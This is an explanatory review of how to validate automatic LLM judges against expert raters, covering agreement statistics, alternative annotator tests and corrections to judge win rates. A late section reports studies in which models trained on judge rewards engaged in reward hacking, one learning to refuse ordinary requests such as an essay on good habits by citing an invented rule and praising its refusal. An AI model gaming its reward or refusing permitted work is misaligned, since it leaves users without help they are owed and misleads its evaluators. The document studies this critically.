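Someone with the right degree may still know little about a particular question. Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, tested how this affects experts' agreement with an automatic judge. The judge scores long reports that answer research questions in computer science, using four measures: whether the report covers the necessary points, whether its paragraphs are relevant, whether its claims have support in the cited sources, and whether each citation supports its claim.

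In the first of two settings, four computer scientists, whom Hwang and colleagues call "near-experts", each judged reports on five questions they had picked as within or near their own field. In the second, five "deep experts" each wrote five questions about a topic they knew intimately and judged the reports that answered them. The judge agreed with the near-experts' overall preference on 65.0% of 60 pairs and with the deep experts' on 57.3% of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge's preferences are closer to a general researcher's than to a specialist's.

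The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Even if every pair were independent, the difference of 7.7 points would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The questions also changed between the two settings, a mathematician joined the panel, and another report-writing system replaced Elicit. That last change should have helped the judge, because the judge and people regularly disagreed on Elicit.

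When Hwang and colleagues assigned questions at random, so that many probably lay outside the rater's speciality, agreement with the judge was only 51.6%. This third result doesn't fit a simple rule that raters with less knowledge agree more with the judge, perhaps because the procedure was different. The raters given random questions only ranked the reports, whereas the near-experts and deep experts first rated each report on the judge's own four measures. Doing so may have led them to give relevance and citations more weight in their overall choice.

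Topic knowledge also affected how raters responded to the judge. Hwang and colleagues took passages whose relevance the raters and the judge had assessed differently, and showed the raters the judge's reasons. Near-experts and deep experts insisted on their own answer about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. Otherwise, near-experts more often switched to the judge's answer, while deep experts tended to call the matter subjective. If a team shows raters the judge's verdict before they settle on their own, less specialised raters will probably agree with it more often, whether or not it is right.

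An automatic judge can lack topic knowledge too. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full answers and then mark answers from six language models as correct or incorrect. They also used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Without a correct reference answer, the automatic judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference, its kappa with the experts was just 0.16.

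An expert's reference answer largely fixed the problem. With one, a small model (Qwen 2.5 7B) could judge better than GPT-4o could without one. But the reference had to be right. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

These questions have correct answers and a research plan does not, but a plan or legal memo still contains claims that only someone who knows the subject can check. When neither the judge nor the panel can check them, both may rely on how convincing the text sounds, and they could then agree closely for a reason unrelated to quality. A panel is most informative where its members know things the judge does not.

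### Seniority and the form of the question

Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers could tell apart documents of different quality, and whether this depended on how they were asked to judge them. For each of 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting arguments against a court filing or preparing a checklist for a share sale, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to write one document at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", defined by qualities such as depth, precision and judgement. On some tasks, a lawyer scored the three documents against a rubric written by other legal experts. On others, the lawyer compared two documents at a time and picked the better one.

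In direct comparisons, the lawyers picked the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. With rubrics, the higher-level document got the better score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and an assessment took more than twice as long. Pooling the lawyers' answers widened the gap. The pooled choices put the excellent level above the intermediate one on 29 of the 30 tasks, while the average rubric scores did so on 17, close to the 15 expected by chance. More lawyers would not have helped the rubric scores much, because both documents received the same number of points in about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion.

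With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the form of the question even reversed the direction. In direct comparisons, it favoured the higher-level document 59.9% of the time, but its rubric scores did so only 42.7% of the time. The rubrics award points for required content and deduct them for faults such as irrelevant or invented material. GPT-5.4 gave better documents more points but also deducted more:

| Level of the document | Points awarded | Points deducted | Total |
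|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

If a paper compares a judge's rubric scores with experts' direct choices, the two may disagree because of the difference in format rather than any difference between the judge and the experts.

Direct comparison may not reveal the experts' real opinion, because the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore took 300 comparisons, replaced the weaker document in each with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat them. The lawyers picked the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

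Yang and colleagues separate the effect of length from everything else by assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. The first win rate is then 50 + Q + L and the second is 50 + Q − L, where L is the part associated with length and Q is the rest. Solving for both gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two thirds of the original lead was associated with length. A judge with a crude preference for long documents would therefore have agreed with these lawyers quite often. The association needn't reflect a bias, since a longer memo may cover more of what a client needs, and rewriting the weaker documents may have changed more than their length.

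The preference also varied with experience:

| Years of practice | Lawyers | Higher-level document chosen in direct comparison | Higher-level document scored better with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8 to 11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12 to 15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16 to 19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

The most experienced lawyers chose the "right" document least often, but this may not mean they were worse at recognising quality. The "right" document is only the one Claude's instructions asked for, and it is nearly always the longer one. The third column therefore also shows, almost exactly, how often each group chose the longer document. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, or they may have read less carefully. The groups are too small to support any conclusion except that the trend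 deserves a proper test.

The trend would matter to someone validating a judge under either explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level document in 89.0% of direct comparisons. If its choices and the lawyers' were otherwise unrelated, it would match lawyers with four to seven years' experience on about 69% of pairs and those with 20 years or more on about 54%. A law firm could therefore find the same judge useful or close to worthless, depending on which lawyers it asked.

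### Authors as raters

Authors who rate outputs usually know which system they and their co-authors hope will win. Neutral labels help, but an author who has worked with a system for months may still recognise its style. If the authors also wrote the criteria, they will tend to resolve unclear cases as they intended, while an outside expert might resolve them differently.

Sometimes, though, the author is the best-informed rater available. Yang and Liu (2026), in *ProcessPrefBench*, tested whether an assistant can learn from one conversation how a user likes work to be done and apply this in a later one. For example, a product manager tells the assistant to analyse products by who uses them and how, and six weeks later asks about a different product without repeating the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers 0, 1 or 2 for how well they followed the preference. To check these scores,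 Yang and Liu had two people rate 30 of the answers. One was an author and also one of the users whose preferences the benchmark tests. This rater knew those preferences best, but also had the most reason to see them respected in the answers.

Yang and Liu hid the model, the test condition and the judge's scores from both raters, which removes the most direct route for bias. They also disclosed the author's double role. They found that the remaining disagreements were mostly about answers that required specialised knowledge, and that the rater without that knowledge gave these answers systematically higher scores. In a comparison between two systems, such leniency would favour the one that makes more technical claims, whether or not they are correct.

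### What a calibration meeting changes

Yang and Liu's two raters first scored the answers independently, with a kappa of 0.27. They then discussed where the boundaries between 0, 1 and 2 should lie and scored the same answers again, and kappa rose to 0.72. Teams often hold calibration meetings like this one because raters who see the same things in an answer will still score it differently if one gives a 2 for any visible effort and another only for a changed argument.

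The rise shows that the two raters could agree on these answers after discussing them, but not how well they would agree on new ones. Suppose two raters each choose A on half of 50 pairs and agree on 32 of them, which gives a kappa of 0.28. They discuss the 18 disputed pairs, and one switches to the other's choice on 11 of them. They now agree on 43 pairs, and kappa is 0.72. This could happen because they found a better rule, because one remembered what the other had said, or because one was more stubborn. Yang and Liu state that their figure does not measure reliability on new items.

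To check whether a meeting has worked, a team can have the raters discuss one batch of outputs and then score a second batch without talking. Agreement on the second batch estimates how reliable the calibrated raters are. Agreement before any discussion, which was not very high in Yang and Liu's study, is also worth reporting because it shows roughly how well two people would agree with only the written instructions.

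High agreement after a meeting also doesn't make the raters right. In SummEval, the experts' kappa after their first round of ratings was 0.413, lower than the crowd workers' 0.492, so agreement isn't a measure of expertise. A second round raised the experts' kappa to 0.7127.

Discussion also reduces the number of independent opinions. If three experts settle their differences and then all vote for system A, they have given one joint verdict. If they use the automatic judge's rubric to settle disputes, they will also tend to agree more with the judge.

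Raters can agree with each other but not with the judge. Yang and Liu's two raters also marked which answers had serious failures, such as invented evidence, and agreed on 29 of 30 answers. One rater flagged four answers and the other flagged three, while the judge flagged 12. Even after the meeting, the judge's kappa with each rater on these failures was below 0.4.

### What a paper should disclose about its raters

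Some of the healthcare studies in the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues left out their evaluators' qualifications. A reader needs that information and several other facts to tell what a panel's agreement is worth:

- The raters' field, years of practice and knowledge of the specific tasks. Yang and colleagues publish the first two for their lawyers, which is why the trend with seniority is visible at all. They also let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise and report how often this happened.
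- How the team found and paid the raters, and any connection they have with the authors or with a system under test. If an author rated outputs, the paper should also give the result without that person's ratings.
- What the raters saw before they chose, including rubrics, reference answers and the judge's verdict, and whether they could use a chatbot or look things up.
- Whether the raters discussed their answers, and their agreement before and after, with a note on whether the later figure comes from the same items.
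- The result for each rater or group. Yang and colleagues removed each lawyer in turn and found that the overall 66.9% only moved between 66.1% and 67.5%, so no single lawyer was responsible for it.

The paper should also state whose judgement the panel is meant to represent. Hwang and colleagues recommend specialists, ideally with questions they wrote themselves, if the judge must assess detailed content, and people with more general knowledge if it is meant to predict what ordinary users would think. "Three domain experts agreed with our judge" omits this information. A more useful sentence would be: "Three tax lawyers with 6 to 12 years' practice, none connected with the authors, each compared 60 pairs of memos on topics they handle at work, without seeing the rubric or conferring."

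## Tests that ask for more than the direction

Agreement between experts and a judge on which system is better does not show whether the judge is as good as an additional expert, which a developer needs to know before they stop paying experts. It also does not show how large a new system's lead is, which someone needs to know to decide whether the system is worth its price.

### How often experts agree with each other

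Whether 66% agreement is good depends on how often another expert would have agreed. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare pairs of long research reports, with three of them judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement, apparently measured by kappa, was higher for law (0.503) and science (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). A match rate that is mediocre for a judge of legal reports could therefore be excellent for a judge of reports on the arts. The choice of pairs also affects agreement. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports on each question, so the experts faced many close calls.

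Lv and colleagues used the experts' choices to train a model that writes a scoring rubric for each question. On pairs held back from training, the report that most experts preferred got the higher rubric score 65.68% of the time. They treat 71.4%, the rate at which one expert agreed with another, as the practical upper limit and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But they compared the model with a majority of three experts, which is less noisy than a single expert's vote.

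The true limit depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. If the same share of experts would favour the better-liked report on every pair, that share must be about 83% to produce 71.4% agreement, and a judge that always picked the favoured report would match the majority of three on 92% of pairs. At the other extreme, experts all agree on 43% of pairs and are evenly split on the rest. Even the best judge can only guess on the split pairs, so it matches the majority on 71.4% of pairs overall. The rubric model is therefore at least 6 points below the limit, and could be as many as 26.

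The same two cases imply that a fourth expert would match the majority of the other three on between 71% and 78% of pairs. With about 565 held-out pairs, the model's 65.68% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the model probably does worse than another expert would.

### Why agreement with a consensus flatters the judge

Comparing a judge with a consensus can also make it look much better than the experts. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score a model's business recommendations from 1 to 5 on four criteria. To check these scores, 16 practising managers rated ten of the recommendations on the same criteria, giving 40 scores each. Two managers' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.158, while the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean scores.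 Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge follows the experts' collective opinion more consistently than any single expert follows another's.

Much of this gap comes from averaging. One manager's scores contain a lot of personal noise, which largely cancels out in the mean of 16. If two experts correlate at r, another expert of the same kind should correlate with the mean of k experts at

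r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.158 and k = 16, the formula gives 0.34 as the expected correlation between the consensus and a seventeenth manager who is no better than the others. That is more than twice the manager's expected correlation with a single colleague. The judge's 0.715 is about twice what such a manager would reach, while the published comparison suggests it is four or five times as high. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, and ten recommendations are too few to measure the remaining advantage well.

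The high correlation also hides how severe the judge was. Its average score was 3.53, while the managers' was 4.58.

### The alternative annotator test

A fair test compares the judge and an expert with the same group of other experts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a procedure. At least three experts and the judge rate the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100. The tester then proceeds as follows:

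1. Set one expert aside. For each item, measure how close the judge's answer is to those of the remaining experts, and how close the absent expert's answer is. For a choice between two outputs, closeness is the share of the remaining experts who made the same choice. For numerical scores, it is based on the distance between the scores.
2. Find the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the absent expert, and the share on which the expert is at least as close as the judge. If they are equally close on an item, it counts towards both shares.
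3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus a tolerance, ε.
4. Repeat this with each expert set aside in turn, and adjust the p-values because several related tests raise the risk of a false positive.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of experts against whom the judge's result is significant. The judge passes if the winning rate is at least 0.5.

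For step 3, let d̄ be the expert's share minus the judge's share, and s the standard deviation of this difference across the n items. The test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

and a sufficiently negative value counts as a win for the judge.

The tolerance ε allows for the higher cost of human ratings. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Before the adjustment in step 4, a judge tested on 50 items with no ties must be closer than the expert on at least 31 items to win at ε = 0, but on only 26 at ε = 0.2. With a large enough sample, a judge that was closer on only 42% of items would also win at ε = 0.2, because its 16-point deficit (42% against 58%) is smaller than the tolerance. A judge that passes at ε = 0.2 is therefore good enough given its price, but may still be worse than an expert.

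Calderon and colleagues tried six language models, all now old, on ten sets of human annotations. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with chatbots. This set is the closest of the ten to a directional test, and GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on it 68% of the time. The experts had rated only about 82 items each, so low statistical power may partly explain the failure.

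The test also rewards answers near the middle of the experts' opinions. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their measure predicts the majority vote or the mean score. When experts disagree widely, a judge can score well without recognising quality. If the experts' scores correlate at less than 0.5, a judge that gave every item the experts' overall average score would usually be closer to the other experts than a real expert would.

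Something like this may have happened with SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. A small Mistral model's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o's. Yet the Mistral model was at least as close as the absent expert on 62% of items, and GPT-4o on 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to an uneven spread of scores, and offer a variant of the test for such data. Neither model passed in this comparison, but the closeness figures alone would have favoured the weaker Mistral model.

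### Three lawyers and fifty exam answers

The automatic grading in *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) passes much more convincingly. The questions come from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three language models graded each long answer, and the lowest score counted. Three experts with Swiss law degrees, who had all completed or were working on doctorates, independently scored 50 randomly drawn answers from 0 to 10. The experts' scores correlated at 0.70 on average and differed by about two points.

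The team then ran the alternative annotator test with no tolerance:

| Expert set aside | Judge closer to the other two | Expert closer | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 | 0.002 |
| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 | 0.009 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 | 0.001 |

For Expert 1, d̄ is (14 − 36)/50, or −0.44, and t is about −3.4. The judge won against all three experts, so its winning rate is 1.00. It could not have done this by giving every answer the same score, because the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.70 and a constant score would usually have been further from the other two experts' scores than the left-out expert's score was.

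The result depends on expert help that is rarely available for weakly verifiable tasks. Law professors wrote model answers to the exam questions, and two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, refined the judge's instructions until it followed those answers well. Krumdick and colleagues found that a correct reference answer can matter more than the strength of the judge.

Fan and colleagues used the judge to rank 35 language models. The test supports using it in place of another grader on a typical answer, but doesn't show whether its remaining errors favour some models over others. Such a bias could put the models in the wrong order.

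### When experts rate different items

The alternative annotator test requires each expert to rate many of the same items. In the research-plan study, 25 experts made about 12 comparisons each, so a separate test for each expert would have had almost no power. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its team includes all three researchers who developed the original test.

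The new test, AltRA-Test, needs at least three human ratings per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them. A program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human ratings for each. It calculates how well these ratings agree, using Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one rating per item with the judge's and calculates alpha again. After many such draws, the judge passes if the loss of agreement is smaller than a set margin in at least 95% of them. For panels of three, the margin is

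0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human ratings)

If the human ratings have an alpha of 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so alpha with the judge included may fall to just above 0.34. The margin is smaller when people agree more closely. Always giving the same score can help a judge in the older test but not in this one, because alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance.

Omar and colleagues simulated annotators and judges with known error rates. With 100 items, the test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They also checked the test on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

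Judges often failed on the other data. Across 20 data sets and 18 models, judges that reasoned step by step before answering passed in 71 of 201 cases. Using the best prompt for each judge raised this to 95, although choosing a prompt after seeing the results makes passing easier. Every judge failed on a set of persuasiveness ratings, where people agreed moderately (alpha 0.31), and on a set about loneliness, where people agreed very closely (0.90).

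The test means little when people hardly agree, because the margin is then wide and there is little agreement for a poor judge to reduce. In the simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Agreement was below this level in most of their data sets of preferences between generated outputs.

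The experts who compared research plans probably did too, since they agreed so little on single goals. A pass there would show only that one unpredictable vote can replace another. A directional test can still be informative, because an average preference can be clear even when single votes are unpredictable.

### Correcting the judge's win rate

To find out how large a lead is, a team can treat the judge's win rate as a biased measurement and use the experts to estimate the bias. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it adds the average gap between experts and judge to the judge's result:

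corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the large set + (experts' win rate − judge's win rate on the labelled set)

Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 2,000 pairs and gives A a win rate of 0.67. On another 100 pairs, drawn at random from the same kind of task, experts also vote. There are no ties, and the verdicts on these 100 pairs are:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
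| **Experts pick A** | 46 | 11 |
| **Experts pick B** | 19 | 24 |

The judge prefers A in 65 of the 100 pairs and the experts prefer it in 57, so the judge seems to overstate A's win rate by 0.08. The corrected value is 0.67 − 0.08 = 0.59. The correction works on average even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the labelled pairs are a random sample.

However, the corrected value is less precise than the experts' own result. Its standard error comes from two sources:

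SE² = Var(J)/N + Var(E − J)/n

Here J is 1 if the judge picks A and 0 if it picks B, E records the experts' choice in the same way, N is 2,000 and n is 100. The first term is tiny because N is large. The second depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. They disagree on 30% of pairs, so the variance of the gap between J and E is 0.30 − 0.08², or about 0.294. The variance of the experts' votes alone is 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.245. Adding the 2,000 automatic verdicts therefore makes the estimate less precise, since the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 0.055, while the experts' win rate of 0.57 has one of about 0.050.

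For two closely matched systems, the simple correction improves on the experts' result only if the judge agrees with them on more than about 75% of pairs. Below that, the gap between judge and experts varies more than the experts' votes do.

### Giving the judge the right weight

The remedy is to apply only part of the judge's information:

weighted win rate = experts' win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on the large set − judge's win rate on the labelled set)

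With λ = 0, this is the experts' result, and with λ = 1 it is the simple correction. The best value depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the experts'. Here it is about 0.37, which gives a win rate of 0.58:

| Estimate | Win rate for A | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.67 | 0.011 | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| Experts alone | 0.57 | 0.050 | 0.47 to 0.67 |
| Simple correction | 0.59 | 0.055 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
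| Best weight | 0.58 | 0.046 | 0.49 to 0.67 |

The best weight reduces the variance by only about 14%. With very many automatic verdicts, the reduction equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', about 0.14 here. The 2,000 verdicts reduce the variance about as much as 16 more expert judgements would. The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it is the least trustworthy because it doesn't account for bias. The other three intervals all include 0.5, so these data don't even settle the direction.

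The squared correlation is therefore a better guide than raw agreement to how useful a judge is for estimation. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends a value of at least 0.4 and considers judges below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the example falls below both thresholds, even though it agrees with the experts on 70% of pairs. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies such corrections to nine common statistical tests and does not report a result when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

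Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on uncorrected judge scores, even when agreement with people is high. In simulations with numerical scores, false positives were most likely around the level of agreement that researchers usually call "almost perfect". To see how this can happen, suppose two systems are equally good, and a judge reproduces the experts' scores exactly except for a small bonus to one system. The judge's scores correlate almost perfectly with the experts', but the test finds a significant difference that doesn't exist, because there is little of the noise that might have hidden the bonus.

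### How many expert labels to buy

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same reasoning to plan a study. The judge rates all N items, experts then rate a random subset, and the final estimate combines both sets of ratings. Teams usually use the experts' ratings only to approve the judge and leave them out of the result. Because the team sets each item's chance of going to an expert, the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts the experts badly, although the study becomes more expensive.

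To plan the study, the team starts with n*, the number of expert ratings it would need without a judge. The number n that it needs with one follows from

N/n* = 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²)

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the experts' ratings and the best prediction of them from the judge's. As N grows, n falls towards n*(1 − ρ²) but never below it.

Take n* = 200, which is roughly what a sign test needs to detect a 60% win rate. With 2,000 judged pairs, the formula gives the numbers below. The second column shows what each squared correlation means for a judge with even-handed errors and two closely matched systems:

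| Squared correlation | Agreement with an expert | Expert labels needed | Minimum with unlimited judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 69% | 175 | 172 |
| 0.20 | 72% | 164 | 160 |
| 0.40 | 82% | 125 | 120 |
| 0.70 | 92% | 65 | 60 |

The last row is Kim's own example. Reducing the number of labels from 200 to 65 requires a far better judge than most that researchers have tested on open-ended work. GPT-5-Thinking, the best of the three judges in the research-plan study, matched the expert majority on 75.3% of goals.

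The team also has to estimate the squared correlation from a pilot study, and an estimate from a small pilot can be far off. If 30 pilot items give an estimate of 0.70, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.85. If the true value were 0.47, the team would need about 112 expert labels, so a study with 65 would be much too small.

Experts can reach the same precision with fewer ratings if they concentrate on the items that the judge predicts badly. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. The smallest design with the precision of 200 expert ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The saving is modest, and Kim finds that it is at most about 13%, when the judge is very good on one group and almost useless on the other. A poor split can require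 many more ratings. Taking 150 from the first group and 45 from the second would give the same precision with more than twice as many ratings as the smallest design.

### What limits the savings

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, whatever method the team uses to correct the judge's bias. The judge's accuracy is how often its verdicts are correct. The result applies to tasks where every answer is either right or wrong and the aim is to estimate how often the system is right. The judge must also do better than chance, because reversing the verdicts of a judge that was always wrong would make them all correct.

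For example, suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. The judge is most useful if all ten of its errors are right answers marked wrong. The squared correlation is then 0.44, so the judge can save at most 44% of the labels. If it instead makes five errors of each kind, the limit falls to 20%. A judge that is right 90% of the time may therefore save few labels, because most of the answers are right anyway and the judge is useful mainly for finding the few that are wrong.

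This limit matters most for the newest models, which have no stronger judge. It doesn't apply directly to research plans or legal memos, where no answer key defines accuracy. A judge that avoids the limit may still save few labels. In the worked example, the judge matched the experts on 70% of pairs, well above system A's 57% win rate, but saved only about 14% of the labels.

On weakly verifiable tasks, disagreement between experts also limits how closely a judge can match their votes. A judge is given only the two outputs, so it can't predict the part of a vote that depends on which expert reads them. If each pair gets one expert's vote, the squared correlation between judge and votes can't exceed the correlation between two experts. For the research reports that Lv and colleagues studied, the experts' kappa of 0.428 puts that limit at about 0.43. Even a perfect judge of what most experts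 prefer would only just reach Arawjo's recommended 0.4, and the evaluation would still need more than half of the expert labels.

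## When agreement with experts is not enough

The experts' win rate describes only their preference between the outputs they read, and a larger panel would make the estimate more precise without changing this. If the developer goes on training against the judge, later outputs may exploit the judge's errors in ways the experts never saw. The preferred output may also be too poor to use. When the output is a plan, experts who read it can only guess how well it will work.

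### How training finds a judge's errors

An error that affects one output in 10,000 hardly matters when a judge only compares finished systems, but it can matter a great deal when the judge's scores are used as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, even when the scores are wrong.

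Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a model's answers contains a trick that earns a useless answer the top score. A check of 700 answers would miss the trick 93% of the time. If each training step then raises the odds of the trick by 1%, it appears in 1.4% of answers after 500 steps, half after about 930 and 94% after 1,200. Real training is less regular, but a rare error can become constant just as suddenly.

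Ye and Benton work out when an imperfect reward still helps. For one small training step,

change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × judge's advantage)

Here η is the step size. An answer's advantage is the judge's score for it minus the judge's average score for the model's answers to the same prompt. If the expert also gives high ratings to most of the answers that the judge scores above average, the result is positive and the step improves the model.

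This makes precise the claim that a reward only needs to be directionally correct. But the average is over the current model's answers, which change during training, so a correlation measured before training applies only to the first steps. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the correlation between judge and expert fell during training, much as Goel and colleagues' grader came to agree less with a stronger model. The expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, because the formula is only an approximation.

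### High agreement before training, poor results after

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers predicts how well it works as a reward. Liu and colleagues used a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of experts. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores, then measured each judge's agreement with it on 738 other examples. Some judges gave only a score, while "reasoning judges" wrote out their reasoning first.

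Each judge then supplied the reward for training small language models, and gpt-oss-120b scored the results. In the table, "reward hacking" means that the models ended up with high scores from the judge used in training but not from gpt-oss-120b. The sizes are in billions of parameters:

| Judge used in training | Agreement before training (alpha) | Result according to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
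| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.893 | Scores kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.859 | Scores kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the one with the lowest agreement seemed to work. The agreement values don't predict which judges fail in training, even though any of them would be considered excellent in a paper that validates a judge.

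When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found that these were failures too. A Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It cited an invented rule and praised its own refusal. They found this pattern consistently across the 100 answers they inspected. The scores had risen slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps, as one would expect if a rare trick had started to become common.

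Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this pattern, but the judge still gave such answers high scores. A second judge, GPT-4.1, made the same mistake. On a public benchmark where it compares pieces of creative writing, it preferred the Llama model to the baseline system about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model above Gemini 2.5. Both judges come from OpenAI, so the study doesn't show that a judge from another company would do the same.

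No human panel took part, but anyone who had asked for an essay would have noticed that the response didn't contain one. A few people reading ten answers each from the final model would probably have found the problem. Even a very small check can catch a failure this obvious if it uses outputs produced after training.

### An expert check repeated during training

In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to coach people using motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons for change. GPT-5.4-mini scored each of the coach's replies from 1 to 5 on three aspects, and the coach learned from pairs in which one reply scored higher. They checked GPT-5.4-mini's judgements against an expert's at four points during training.

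A second model played the client and was trained on the same scores in reverse, so it learned to produce remarks that the coach handled badly. Over eight rounds, the share of its remarks that were mainly emotional rose from 13.5% to 82.5%. Long and colleagues attribute this to the judge's rubric, which keeps two of the coach's three scores low when the client is emotional. Neither model was instructed to use emotion in this way, so the example shows how closely training can follow a detail of the scoring rules.

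For the expert check, a trained practitioner compared 20 pairs of replies from each of four rounds without seeing the judge's scores or the round:

| Training round | Pairs on which the expert agreed with the judge | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 6 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 9 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| 12 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |

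Eighty pairs are too few to establish that the judge got worse during training, although the decline looks like that. Agreement dropped 25 points from round 3 to round 9, with a 95% interval from a rise of 1 point to a drop of 48, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.13. That p-value overstates the evidence, because the comparison uses the highest and lowest of four results. If the true agreement had been 77.5% in every round, the best and worst rounds would still have differed by five or more pairs about a third of the time. A test for a steady trend across all four rounds gives a p-value of about 0.15. The team would have needed about 43 pairs in each of the two rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 90% to 65%.

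Long and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because the coach improved. Early on, one reply often contained a clear mistake, while later both were competent and differed only in details such as timing or phrasing. This is plausible, since judges and people usually disagree most on close calls. A more worrying possibility is that the coach had learned to exploit the judge's errors, which would also lower agreement on pairs from the same round. The expert could help distinguish these explanations by comparing replies from round 12 with replies from round 3. If the expert clearly preferred the later ones, the lower agreement within rounds would matter much less.

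Nobody made that comparison. The coach's average score rose from 2.80 after the first round to 4.25 after the twelfth, but the judge that gave those scores also supplied the reward. The coach's ranking above GPT-5.5 came from that judge too. Long and colleagues name a full expert evaluation as one of the next steps.

The choice of pairs may also have inflated the judge's agreement with the expert. Long and colleagues took the pairs with the largest differences in the judge's scores, which should be the easiest. Within this selection, though, the size of the difference had no visible effect: the expert agreed with the judge on 31 of the 40 pairs with the largest differences and on 31 of the other 40. The judge's preference also depended on how the simulated conversation continued, while the expert saw only the two replies, so some of their disagreements may reflect different information.

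### Collecting fresh expert feedback

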